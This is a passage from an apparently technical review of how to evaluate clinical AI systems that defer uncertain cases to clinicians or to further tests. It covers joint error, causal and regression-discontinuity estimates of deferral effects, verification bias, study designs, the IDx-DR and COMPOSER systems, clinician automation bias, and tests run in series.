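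Joint error counts a miss and a false alarm equally. With the losses used earlier (100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm), a pathway with 10 misses and 66 false alarms has a loss of 1,330, while one with 40 misses and 36 false alarms has a loss of 4,180. Both make 76 errors. It is therefore better to report joint sensitivity and specificity, as Dvijotham and colleagues did for CoDoC, or to weight each error by its loss.

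Any joint score also depends on where the clinicians' answers come from, and studies of learning to defer have often simulated them. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. A rule that learned which of the two to trust also reached 92.0%, so deferral did not improve on the AI's accuracy. On two larger datasets, where the researchers simulated the AI's answers, the same kind of rule was more accurate than either alone. This suggests that simulation can make deferral look too easy, though the small size of the first dataset could also explain the difference. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers had to pool them into one average reader, and the rule could not learn each radiologist's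 strengths.

A version with a third option, deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, reached 97.5%. But it did just as well when its only input was the disease in question, so it had probably learned which reader to use for each disease rather than which patients were difficult.

Even real readings may mislead if clinicians made them before any system was deferring cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that clinicians miss more once they know a model has abstained.

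### The effect of deferring a case

Joint error describes how well the whole pathway does, but not how much of that is due to deferral. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment and ask what would have happened to the same case without it. Their framework has four steps:

1. Each case has two possible results: whether the answer is right if the system decides, and whether it is right if the clinician decides.
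2. The effect of deferring the case is the difference between them. It is +1 if only the clinician is right, −1 if only the system is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.
3. The system gives each case a deferral score, which is higher when a clinician seems more likely to do better, and defers every case at or above a threshold.
4. The average effect over the deferred cases shows what deferral did for them.

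If evaluators know the system's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer for every deferred case, they can measure the effect of deferral on accuracy by counting errors. At 80% coverage in the example above, the system would have misjudged 60 of the 200 deferred patients, and the clinicians misjudged 40. Deferral raised accuracy for these patients by 10 percentage points, but raised accuracy across all 1,000 patients by only 2 points because the system did not defer the other 800.

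Palomba and colleagues prove that the overall gain always equals the average effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred. An auditor who has only the totals can therefore work out the average effect. But the two measures can be highest at different thresholds. At 60% coverage, the average effect in the example drops to 6 points, but the overall gain rises to 2.4 points because more patients benefit. A hospital that picked the threshold with the largest effect per deferred patient would defer too few patients.

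The method also gives results for separate groups of patients. Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on chest X-rays that radiologists had also read. With the most accurate deferral method, deferring a fifth of the X-rays raised accuracy on those X-rays by about 21 points. The gain was 26 points for men, but smaller and not statistically significant for women. They conclude that deferral benefits male patients and not female ones, which is too strong a conclusion from this evidence. Fewer than 200 X-rays were deferred, the threshold for significance was extremely strict (p below 0.000075), and they tested whether each group's gain differed from zero, not whether the gains for men and women differed from each other.

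The framework assumes that deferring one case does not affect the result of another. This is reasonable for stored images, but in a busy clinic, deferring more patients lengthens the queue, and tired or hurried clinicians may do worse on all the deferred cases.

### Comparing cases at the threshold

Evaluators often have only one answer per case. If a hospital lets software decide some cases and defers the rest to clinicians, no clinician answers the cases the software decided, and the supplier may not release the software's answers for the deferred cases. Comparing the two groups' error rates would be misleading because the deferred cases are harder.

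Palomba and colleagues suggest a regression discontinuity, which compares only cases just above and just below the threshold. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016) explain in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* that these patients should be alike in both measured and unmeasured ways, especially if random measurement error helps determine which side of the threshold they fall on.

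Suppose the system defers every patient with a deferral score of 0.60 or more. Clinicians are right for 88% of the patients just above 0.60, and the system is right for 85% of those just below. The estimated effect of deferral at the threshold is then a gain of 3 percentage points in accuracy. Few patients score almost exactly 0.60, so analysts fit a line to the results on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

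This works only under a continuity assumption. If clinicians assessed every patient, their average accuracy would have to change smoothly as the score passed 0.60, and so would the system's. The assumption fails if clinicians take extra care over a case because it is labelled "deferred". It can also fail if staff can influence the score, for example if a worried nurse repeats a measurement until the system defers the patient.

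Nobody can verify the assumption directly, because each line is visible on only one side of the threshold. But some checks can show that it is false. An unusual number of patients just above the threshold suggests that someone is manipulating the score. Patients' ages and earlier illnesses should not change abruptly at the threshold, and there should be no gap at a made-up threshold where nothing changes.

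The result holds only near the threshold because evaluators can't estimate both the clinicians' and the system's answers elsewhere without guessing. At a score of 0.90, they have clinicians' answers but no system answers for similar patients, so the estimated effect would depend on how they extrapolated from the system's answers at other scores. If two hospitals use different thresholds, evaluators can estimate the effect between those thresholds, but this requires further assumptions.

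The effect of deferral should be close to zero at the best threshold. If clinicians were better than the system there, the hospital could gain by deferring more cases, and if they were worse, it could gain by deferring fewer. An effect of zero at the threshold therefore does not mean that deferral is useless. In the worked example, 60% coverage gives the fewest errors. Clinicians make 12 errors to the system's 10 in the group just inside that boundary, and 20 to the system's 24 in the group just outside. These differences are small, but deferral prevents 24 errors in all.

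Palomba and colleagues found this pattern in simulated data. The estimated effect was strongly negative when the system kept 20% of cases, strongly positive when it kept 60%, and near zero in between, where overall accuracy peaked. Most estimates on real data were not statistically significant, partly because a regression discontinuity uses few of the cases.

The same method can measure effects on patients instead of accuracy. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used it to study an alert at Stanford Hospital. A model gave ward patients a risk score from 0 to 100, and a score of 65 triggered an alert that prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. For patients at the threshold, the alert cut the chance of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive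 care or a cardiopulmonary arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

The result passed its checks. Scores did not bunch at 65, and patients on either side were similar in age and other illnesses. Wards where the model ran without staff seeing its scores had no significant gap at 65. The result is still fragile because it relies on 963 of 9,938 patients, and the confidence interval included zero when the analysis extended to patients more than nine points from the threshold. The estimate for deaths was −0.4 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6, which is consistent with substantial benefit or harm.

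Gallo and colleagues point out that they measured the combined effect of the model, the alert and the meeting, because all three took effect at 65. In principle, a regression discontinuity can isolate one component if nothing else changes at the threshold. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* uses this method to study the effect of the label "abnormal" on a blood test for prostate cancer. A man's risk is almost the same just below the limit as just above it, so a jump in follow-up examinations there must come from the label.

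### Verification bias

Most of these measures require the true diagnosis, which is often missing for patients whom a system has cleared. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* explains that the definitive test may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone, so doctors usually reserve it for people with a positive first result. A miss, like a mistaken downward override, may therefore never be discovered, and the record then counts the patient as correctly cleared.

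Giving the definitive test mainly to flagged patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, an error that *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls verification bias. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, of whom 40 are ill, and clears 900, of whom 10 are ill. Its sensitivity is 80% (40 of 50) and its specificity about 94% (890 of 950). The hospital tests all 100 flagged patients but only 90 of those cleared, chosen at random, and finds one of the 90 ill. Among the patients tested, sensitivity appears to be 98% (40 of 41) and specificity 60% (89 of 149).

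Because the hospital tested one in ten of the cleared patients at random, the evaluators can correct the bias by counting each of those tested patients ten times. This brings the sensitivity estimate back to 80%. But about one time in three, a random sample of 90 would contain none of the ten missed patients, and the corrected estimate would be 100%. If the sample contained two of them, the estimate would be 67%.

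*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* demonstrates the problem in a simulated screening study with 5,000 participants. The 2,500 people with the lower test results included 99 who had the disease. Each of five runs verified only about 50 of these 2,500 people and found 0 to 4 of the 99 missed cases. The study then corrected its estimate of how well the test separated ill from healthy people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, so the same test could look nearly useless or quite good.

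Outside simulations, patients are rarely chosen at random for verification. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, concludes that a programme cannot show that a negative result is safe if it rarely tests the people who receive one. The definitive test can also miss cases. In one study of people living with tuberculosis patients, a single routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases. More than 30% of people with a high software score and a negative sputum test later turned out to have the disease, which means that many apparent false alarms were correct.

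A cancer registry can later reveal cancers that breast screening missed, but *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only 7 of 13 studies had linked women with negative screens to a registry.

Verification bias is a particular problem when measuring deferral, because clinicians examine the deferred patients but often nobody examines those the system clears. Most of the misses discovered will then be the clinicians'. Comparing these misses would make the system's decisions look safer than the clinicians' and might lead a hospital to defer less.

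### What each study design can show

Five common study designs differ in how well they separate the effects of the deferral rule from those of everything else a hospital introduces with it.

| Design | How it works | Evidence about the deferral rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on stored data | Researchers apply the rule to past cases | Joint error, if clinicians would answer deferred cases as they did before |
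| Silent running | The system scores current patients, but staff do not see its output | Which cases it would defer and how many, but not how staff would respond |
| Paired reading | The same patients go through two pathways | The difference in detection, if only the rule differs between the pathways |
| Before-and-after study | Researchers compare results before and after a launch | Very little, because other things change too |
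| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards get the new pathway | The effect on patients, if only the rule differs between the groups |

Replay takes few resources, and researchers can use it to try hundreds of thresholds on the same cases. Its results can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to deferral. An early version of Sharma's brain-scan system reached 98.9% accuracy because near-identical copies of some images were in both the training and test data.

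Silent running avoids this because the patients are new. It also shows how deferrals would vary from day to day, which matters if a clinic can handle a deferral rate of 20% on average but not 35% on a Monday. Since staff do not see the output, it cannot influence which patients get the definitive test. Some cleared patients will have had that test as part of usual care, though they are not a random sample.

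The breast-screening trial AITIC used a paired design, which deals well with one part of verification bias. Suppose both pathways find the same 60 cancers, the first finds 5 others, and the second finds 3 others. If every woman whom either pathway recalls has a full examination, the ratio of their sensitivities is 65 to 63, however many cancers both missed. But a paired study cannot show which pathway leads to fewer interval cancers or deaths, because every woman gets the benefit of both.

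Before-and-after studies, such as the one by Boussina and colleagues, measure patient outcomes, but something other than the system may have caused the change. Gallo and colleagues say that most studies of hospital early-warning scores use this design or report simple associations. They cite a review that found only one trial that randomised individual patients, and that trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

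A randomised trial rules out such other causes, but it measures the combined effect of everything that differs between its groups. Suppose a hospital introduces a model with a deferral rule and hires an extra nurse to see the deferred patients, and deaths fall from 10% to 8%. The rule and the nurse may each have prevented some deaths, or it may be that the nurse alone would have cut deaths to 7% and the rule made things worse. The trial gives the same result either way. The randomised MASAI trial has the same limit.

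To measure the effect of the deferral rule alone, a trial needs two groups with the same model and staff, one with deferral and one without. The trial would have to be large. If the system defers a fifth of patients and improves their outcomes by five percentage points, the overall difference between the groups is only one point, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 25 times as many patients as detecting a five-point one. Researchers can reduce the number by running the rule in the comparison group without acting on it, then comparing only the patients whom the rule deferred with those whom it would have deferred.

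Another option is to randomise deferral only for cases close to the threshold. Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical or unethical, and they are surely right about patients whom the system is likely to misdiagnose. The objection is much weaker near a well-chosen threshold, where the clinician and the system should be about equally likely to be right.

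## What happens to a deferred case

The formula for joint error assumes that a clinician decides every deferred case. In practice, some deferred patients never take up their referral, and others wait without anyone knowing that the system has deferred them.

### Eye images that software cannot grade

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites. IDx-DR became the first system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

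Clinic staff with four hours of training took two photographs of each eye. Within seconds, the software flagged any problem with the area covered or the image quality. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, but nearly a quarter needed three or more retries, and a similar share needed drops to widen their pupils. After these steps, the system still returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of the 852 patients whose true diagnosis was known. Ten of the 33 (30%) had disease serious enough to need a specialist, compared with 24% of the patients whose images the system could grade.

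The trial excluded these 33 patients from its sensitivity and specificity calculations and reported them separately. The table uses the trial's raw counts to add them back under two defaults.

| Patients with ungradable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| All referred | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
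| None referred | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |

The default of referral applies to only 4% of patients, but it raises sensitivity by almost five percentage points. Without it, sensitivity would have fallen below the trial's target of 85%.

Eye screening programmes usually take the conservative default of referring these patients, which works only if the patients attend. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If half of the ten patients with ungradable images and serious disease had ignored their referrals, five would have stayed undiagnosed. Patients whom the system correctly flags can ignore their referrals too, so a programme's real sensitivity depends on attendance in both groups.

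Most people with ungradable images do not turn out to have serious disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. They were older than average, with a mean age of 72. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% had ungradable images again. This last group is a problem for any programme that only repeats the photograph.

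Scotland's programme gives patients with ungradable images a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks into the eye through a microscope. But for years staff did not routinely enter the results in the central database, and 7.6% of everyone screened had an ungradable image and no slit-lamp result on record. An auditor could not have told from the database which of these patients had been examined.

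*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports on 799 patients from an American programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. All had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable image. About 6% had moderate or worse retinopathy, 3% had swelling at the centre of the retina, and another 24% had retinopathy of unrecorded severity. The study concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common than in patients with gradable images. This is fairly reassuring about the patients examined, but the sample excluded anyone who did not have a full examination within the year.

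*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested a system in Thailand that gave results during the visit. Clinics referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) for reasons that included retinopathy, swelling, poor eyesight and ungradable images. This total combines all the reasons, so it does not show how much specialist work came from ungradable images alone. Regional specialists also checked every image, which gave patients whom the system wrongly cleared some protection that a fully autonomous system would not provide. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists the effect of immediate results on referral attendance among the questions the study left open.

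An earlier Thai study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), compared software with human graders on 25,326 images. All of the images were gradable, so the study could not have tested the default. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai sites for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both how well the software performed and how the nurses worked.

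The share of ungradable images also depends on the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a newer system that takes one photograph of each eye with a cheaper, handheld camera, which covers less of the retina and gives less contrast. A clinic that buys the newer system should not assume that the 4% from the IDx-DR trial applies.

### Unfamiliar patients in COMPOSER

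COMPOSER's rejection module, which Shashikumar and colleagues built on conformal prediction, decides which patients are too unfamiliar to score. Every hour, the model does the following:

1. It condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements.
2. It compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
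3. For each set, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
4. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, it labels the patient "indeterminate" and calculates no risk score. Otherwise it calculates a score as usual.

In emergency departments, the module rejected 14–16% of the hours it assessed for patients without sepsis and 7–10% for patients with sepsis. In intensive care, it rejected 25–28% of hours for patients without sepsis and 12–14% for patients with it. A rejection lasts only until the next hour, when new measurements may make the patient look more familiar. In the median of six patient groups, the module rejected every relevant hour for 1.1% of patients with sepsis. The model failed to raise an alarm for about 4–10% of patients with sepsis, so most of its misses came from low scores rather than rejections.

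Boussina and colleagues report that the nurse's alert fires only for a score above the threshold, so an indeterminate patient triggers no alert. Neither they nor Shashikumar and colleagues describe a separate message for indeterminate patients, so the system appears to send nothing about them by default.

A nurse may see no alert from COMPOSER for several other reasons. The patient may have a low score, or the nurse may not have opened the patient's chart, which is when the alert appears. A nurse may also have answered an earlier alert, which blocks new ones for 8 or 12 hours. One of the developers said in a UC San Diego Health announcement (2024) that the system also sends no alert if other conditions explain the patient's pattern with higher confidence. The nurse cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

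The developers' post *Making AI Algorithms Safer* compares the rejection module to a circuit breaker that cuts the power when someone plugs an appliance into the wrong socket. The comparison is apt in that the module stops the model from making predictions from unsuitable data. But nothing visible changes when COMPOSER rejects a patient, whereas an appliance's owner notices when a tripped circuit breaker stops it.

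This may matter most for patients with few measurements. Missing data is one reason for rejection, and staff tend to order fewer tests for patients who do not worry them. The model could therefore give no score for the patients staff watch least. But a low score based on missing data could falsely reassure a nurse, which is one of the dangers the module is meant to prevent.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest dividing indeterminate patients into categories, each with its own advice, such as ordering more blood tests when too many results are missing. They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly rate of rejections, since a sudden rise could show that the model no longer suits the hospital's patients.

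### The fall in sepsis deaths

Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, covering 705 days before COMPOSER went live and 145 days after. As noted earlier, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with a predicted 11.4%. This is a relative reduction of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths than predicted over five months.

Only 0.8 percentage points of this difference are an observed fall, from an average mortality of 10.3% before the launch. The other 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the period after the launch ran from December to April, and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the 95% interval for predicted mortality was 9.8% to 13.0%, and its lower end is very close to the observed figure. The fall was also statistically significant at only one of the two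 hospitals.

Even if COMPOSER did prevent these deaths, the study cannot show whether the rejection module contributed, because no patients had the risk score and nurse alert without it. The study compared the same departments before and after staff were trained and all three components were introduced together.

The rejection module could not have saved a patient directly, because it can only withhold a score and therefore an alert. It may have helped indirectly by sparing nurses false alarms, so that they took the remaining alerts seriously. Each nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month and answered more than half of them by promising to notify a doctor immediately. This fits that explanation, but nurses might have responded just as well to an accurate score without the module. The hospital limits nurses to four patients each, according to an interview by Brooks, so they may also have had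 more time to respond than nurses elsewhere.

The tests on stored data do not isolate the module's effect either. At a second hospital, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than a simple neural network in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to labelling unfamiliar patients indeterminate. But the simple network also lacked the part of COMPOSER that gives less weight to old measurements, and that difference may account for some of the reduction.

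A better test would calculate scores for rejected patients without showing the scores to staff. Researchers could then count the alerts the module had suppressed and find out how many of the patients concerned developed sepsis. Brooks reports that COMPOSER ran silently for nine months before its launch while the team looked for cases where it had done well or misfired. A similar period would be enough to start such a count.

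### Scans that stay in the queue

Radiology worklist tools analyse scans as they arrive and move suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, to the front of the queue. An unflagged scan stays in the ordinary order, whether the software judged it normal or could not analyse it. A radiologist will still read every scan, but moving some forward makes others wait longer.

Suppose 20 scans are waiting in random order and a radiologist takes six minutes to read each one. The average wait before reading starts is 57 minutes. The software then moves four scans to the front:

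| | Number of scans | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9 minutes |
| Unflagged | 16 | 69 minutes |
| All | 20 | 57 minutes |

The average wait for all scans is the same as before. A patient with a bleed that the software flags waits 48 minutes less on average, while a patient with a bleed that it misses waits 12 minutes longer. This may well be worthwhile if the software flags most bleeds. If it flags few bleeds and many harmless scans, it mostly shifts delays from some patients to others. On a busy night, newly flagged scans can also keep overtaking an old unflagged one, so a department might set a maximum wait after which any scan moves up the queue.

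An evaluation that reports only how quickly radiologists read flagged scans will make such a tool look good. It also needs to report the wait for emergencies that the software did not flag, with a separate count for scans that the software failed to analyse. An emergency wrongly left unflagged is usually diagnosed late rather than missed permanently. This changes if radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully, or if a hospital leaves them until morning because the software did not flag them.

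### How clinicians respond to a withheld prediction

The experiment with 259 clinicians mentioned earlier tested the assumption behind replay studies such as CoDoC's, that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues posted the results in 2025 and revised the paper in 2026 as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in nine American states, nearly all working in hospital medicine.

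The clinicians completed an online survey using 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians estimated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give its standard treatment, which was antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

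Each clinician assessed nine cases. For the first three, they worked alone. For the other six, the survey randomly assigned them to one of two groups:

- **All predictions shown.** 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for each of the three conditions.
- **Selective prediction.** 134 clinicians saw most of the scores, but for some conditions they saw a message that the model "defers to you".

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those withheld were correct. No real deferral system could pick out wrong predictions so reliably, but this method let the researchers study how clinicians respond to deferral without a poor deferral rule affecting the results.

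These are the results for the 28 predictions, which the first group saw and the second did not:

| | Working alone | All predictions shown | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
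| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate, leading them to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatments to their previous level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, a statistically significant rise from 31%. They missed about as many when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat these patients may be more harmful than treating them unnecessarily.

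A replay on stored data would have predicted 31 missed treatments for every 100 that deferred patients needed. In this experiment, 42 per 100 were missed.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which selective prediction restored almost completely (62%, against 63% for clinicians working alone). The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. Treatment accuracy was higher with selective prediction than with all predictions shown, but the published tests compared each group with clinicians working alone, not with each other.

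Another weakness is that every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to mistakes in the later ones. A third group working alone on all nine cases would have shown how much. The study was also a 20-minute survey that paid a $50 gift card, and clinicians might take more care over a real patient.

The 28 predictions were also a minority. The other 107 were mostly correct, and both groups saw them. On those, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians working alone, 81% for the group that saw every prediction and 83% for the selective group. Weighted by the number of predictions, overall accuracy was roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Selective prediction therefore seems to have been the most accurate overall, despite the extra missed treatments where the model deferred.

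Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the researchers did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were older and more likely to be physicians.

### Silence as reassurance

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The experiment did not test this explanation, and its results offer evidence both for and against it.

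The diagnoses fit reasonably well with the idea that clinicians found the model's silence reassuring. When the model deferred, clinicians missed more conditions than they did alone and wrongly diagnosed fewer, as one would expect if the silence made them less inclined to diagnose. The treatments fit less well. Reassured clinicians should also have given fewer unneeded treatments, but the rate of unneeded treatment barely changed (41% against 40%). Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, which would be odd if they were reassured.

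Clinicians in the selective group were told what a deferral meant. Before continuing, they had to choose the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. If they still took a deferral as reassurance, a correct explanation at the start was not enough to prevent it, but they may have forgotten the explanation several cases later.

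The researchers also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and stop looking. If so, clinicians should miss treatments mostly when the model showed another condition as likely. If they instead find a missing score reassuring, they should miss treatments even when the other scores are low. Anyone with the experiment's data could check this, although there may be too few cases for a clear answer.

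Availability bias might also explain why deferral worked better in an earlier experiment. Jabbour and colleagues cite a study by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task, in which deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Participants in that study saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so no partial set of predictions could draw their attention.

Very little is known about how to word a deferral. The experiment used a single message, so we cannot tell from it whether a different one would have led to fewer missed treatments. Shashikumar and colleagues cite a study in which a message about unusual cases helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes, but catching a wrong prediction is a different task from making a decision without a prediction. A message such as "No estimate for pneumonia because the X-ray is unclear; pneumonia has not been ruled out" seems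 better than "the model defers to you", since it gives a reason and warns against the likely misreading. Hospitals should test the wording before relying on it, for example by randomly assigning clinicians different wordings of the same deferral.

### When clinicians override an alert

A clinician who dismisses an alert makes a downward override. To judge whether it was appropriate, reviewers must work out what the clinician could have known at the time. They usually take a sample of dismissed alerts and read the patients' records. It helps if they agree beforehand on what would justify a dismissal, and if two clinicians review each record independently. Reviewers should see only what was in the record when the alert appeared, because a dismissal looks much worse to someone who knows that the patient later died.

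Shashikumar and colleagues used a similar review to examine false alarms from the later version of COMPOSER, which consults clinical notes. Two doctors read the records of 50 patients who had triggered alerts but did not meet the definition of sepsis. Both agreed that 31 of them had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. This version was running silently, so no nurse had dismissed these alerts. A nurse who dismissed one of those 31 would have been right that the patient did not have sepsis, but might have delayed treatment for an infection. Both doctors helped write the study, and independent reviewers might have judged the system less favorably.

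An alert can also be correct and not need a response. COMPOSER lets a nurse answer that no infection is suspected, that sepsis treatment or tests are already in progress, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last answer for about 55% of alerts, closed about 6% without answering, and gave one of the other two answers for nearly 40%. Counting both of those answers as overrides would be misleading, because a nurse who says that treatment is in progress agrees with the alert.

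A high override rate may only reflect the low precision of the alerts. Boussina and colleagues chose a threshold at which about 20% of alerts had been correct in earlier tests. Suppose nurses receive 100 such alerts, 20 of them for patients with sepsis. If they dismiss the 80 false alarms and act on the rest, the override rate is 80% and every decision is right. If they dismiss 80 alerts at random, the rate is still 80%, but about 16 of the dismissed alerts are for patients with sepsis.

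The alerts may be worthwhile even in the first case, if acting on 20 of them saves lives and dismissing the other 80 takes little time. A low override rate is no better as evidence, since nurses who pass on every alert without thinking have a rate of zero. An auditor needs to know the share of dismissed alerts that concerned patients with sepsis, and the share of correct alerts that nurses dismissed. The same is true when radiologists dismiss mammography alerts or nurses change a suggested urgency level.

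Boussina and colleagues give some indication of how much a mistaken override might delay treatment. They estimate that an 80-year-old man with sepsis and fairly mild organ dysfunction would wait 14.5 hours for antibiotics if the nurse answered "no infection suspected", and 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a doctor. The dismissal may have caused some of the extra delay, but nurses probably dismissed alerts more often when the signs of infection were faint, and doctors might have been slow to treat those patients anyway.

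## A second test for uncertain cases

A system can also defer a case to another test instead of to a clinician. In sequential testing, patients get a second test only if their first result calls for it. Emergency departments handle chest pain this way, repeating a blood test when the first result is neither low enough to send the patient home nor high enough to admit them. The version of COMPOSER that reads clinical notes does something similar for patients with middling sepsis scores.

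### Tests in series

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The first test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, so it flags 95 of the ill patients and 270 of the 900 healthy ones. Every flagged patient then has a second test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, and the clinic acts only if both tests are positive.

If the tests' errors are independent among ill patients, and also among healthy ones, the pathway has:

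sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

specificity = Sp1 + (1 − Sp1) × Sp2 = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 97%

An ill patient must test positive twice to get treatment, while a healthy patient has two chances to be cleared.

| | First test alone | Both tests positive |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 95 | 85.5 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 270 | 27 |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 76% |
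| Ill patients cleared | 5 | 14.5 |
| False omission rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The positive predictive value and the number of missed patients both almost triple. Whether the second test is worth adding depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. With the losses used earlier (100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a deferral), the first test alone has a total loss of 1,850. Adding the second test raises the total to 1,950, so it does slightly more harm than it prevents.

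A clinic can do better by giving the second test only to patients with intermediate scores on the first. Suppose 60 of the ill patients and 20 of the healthy ones score high enough for the clinic to act immediately. The other 285 flagged patients take the second test, which flags 31.5 of the ill and 25 of the healthy. The pathway now has a sensitivity of 91.5%, a positive predictive value of 67% and a total loss of 1,360.

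When both tests must be positive, their order doesn't affect accuracy, because multiplication gives the same result either way. Order does affect the workload, since starting with the 90%/90% test would flag 180 patients instead of 365, leaving about half as many second tests to run. A clinic might still start with the less accurate test if it is much cheaper or faster.

The opposite rule is to act if either test is positive, which means giving the second test to the 635 patients who tested negative on the first. Sensitivity rises to 99.5% and specificity falls to 63%.

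Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tried two such rules with AI as the second reader. Four radiologists with two to five years' experience each read 300 examinations, a fifth of which showed cancer, and could mark their readings as uncertain. After seeing the AI's output, they had a sensitivity of 70.5% and a specificity of 86.5%. Letting the AI decide the uncertain cases raised specificity to 91.1% and left sensitivity unchanged. Taking the more worrying of the two opinions, with some exceptions, raised sensitivity to 83.9% but cut specificity to 81.5%. (The abstract mistakenly pairs the 83.9% with the 91.1%, which makes this rule look far better than it was.)

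The result for uncertain cases is encouraging, but the researchers excluded every examination that expert radiologists had originally classed as "probably benign", a category that calls for short-term follow-up. The AI therefore resolved cases that junior radiologists were unsure about, but we can't tell how it would perform on cases experts find difficult.

### When both tests make the same mistake

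The formulas fail if whatever misleads the first test also misleads the second. For example, an old scar on the lung could look like tuberculosis to both a computer and a radiologist.

In the example above, the second test would wrongly flag 90 of the 900 healthy patients if everyone took it. If its errors are independent of the first test's, only 27 of those 90 are among the 270 patients already flagged. The two tests may share more errors than that:

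| Healthy patients whom both tests flag | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 27 (independent errors) | 76% |
| 60 | 59% |
| 90 (every error shared) | 49% |

In general, the share of healthy patients with two false alarms is (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + c, where c is the covariance, or how much more often the false alarms coincide than they would by chance. Here c can be as high as 0.07, which would raise the share from 3% to 10%.

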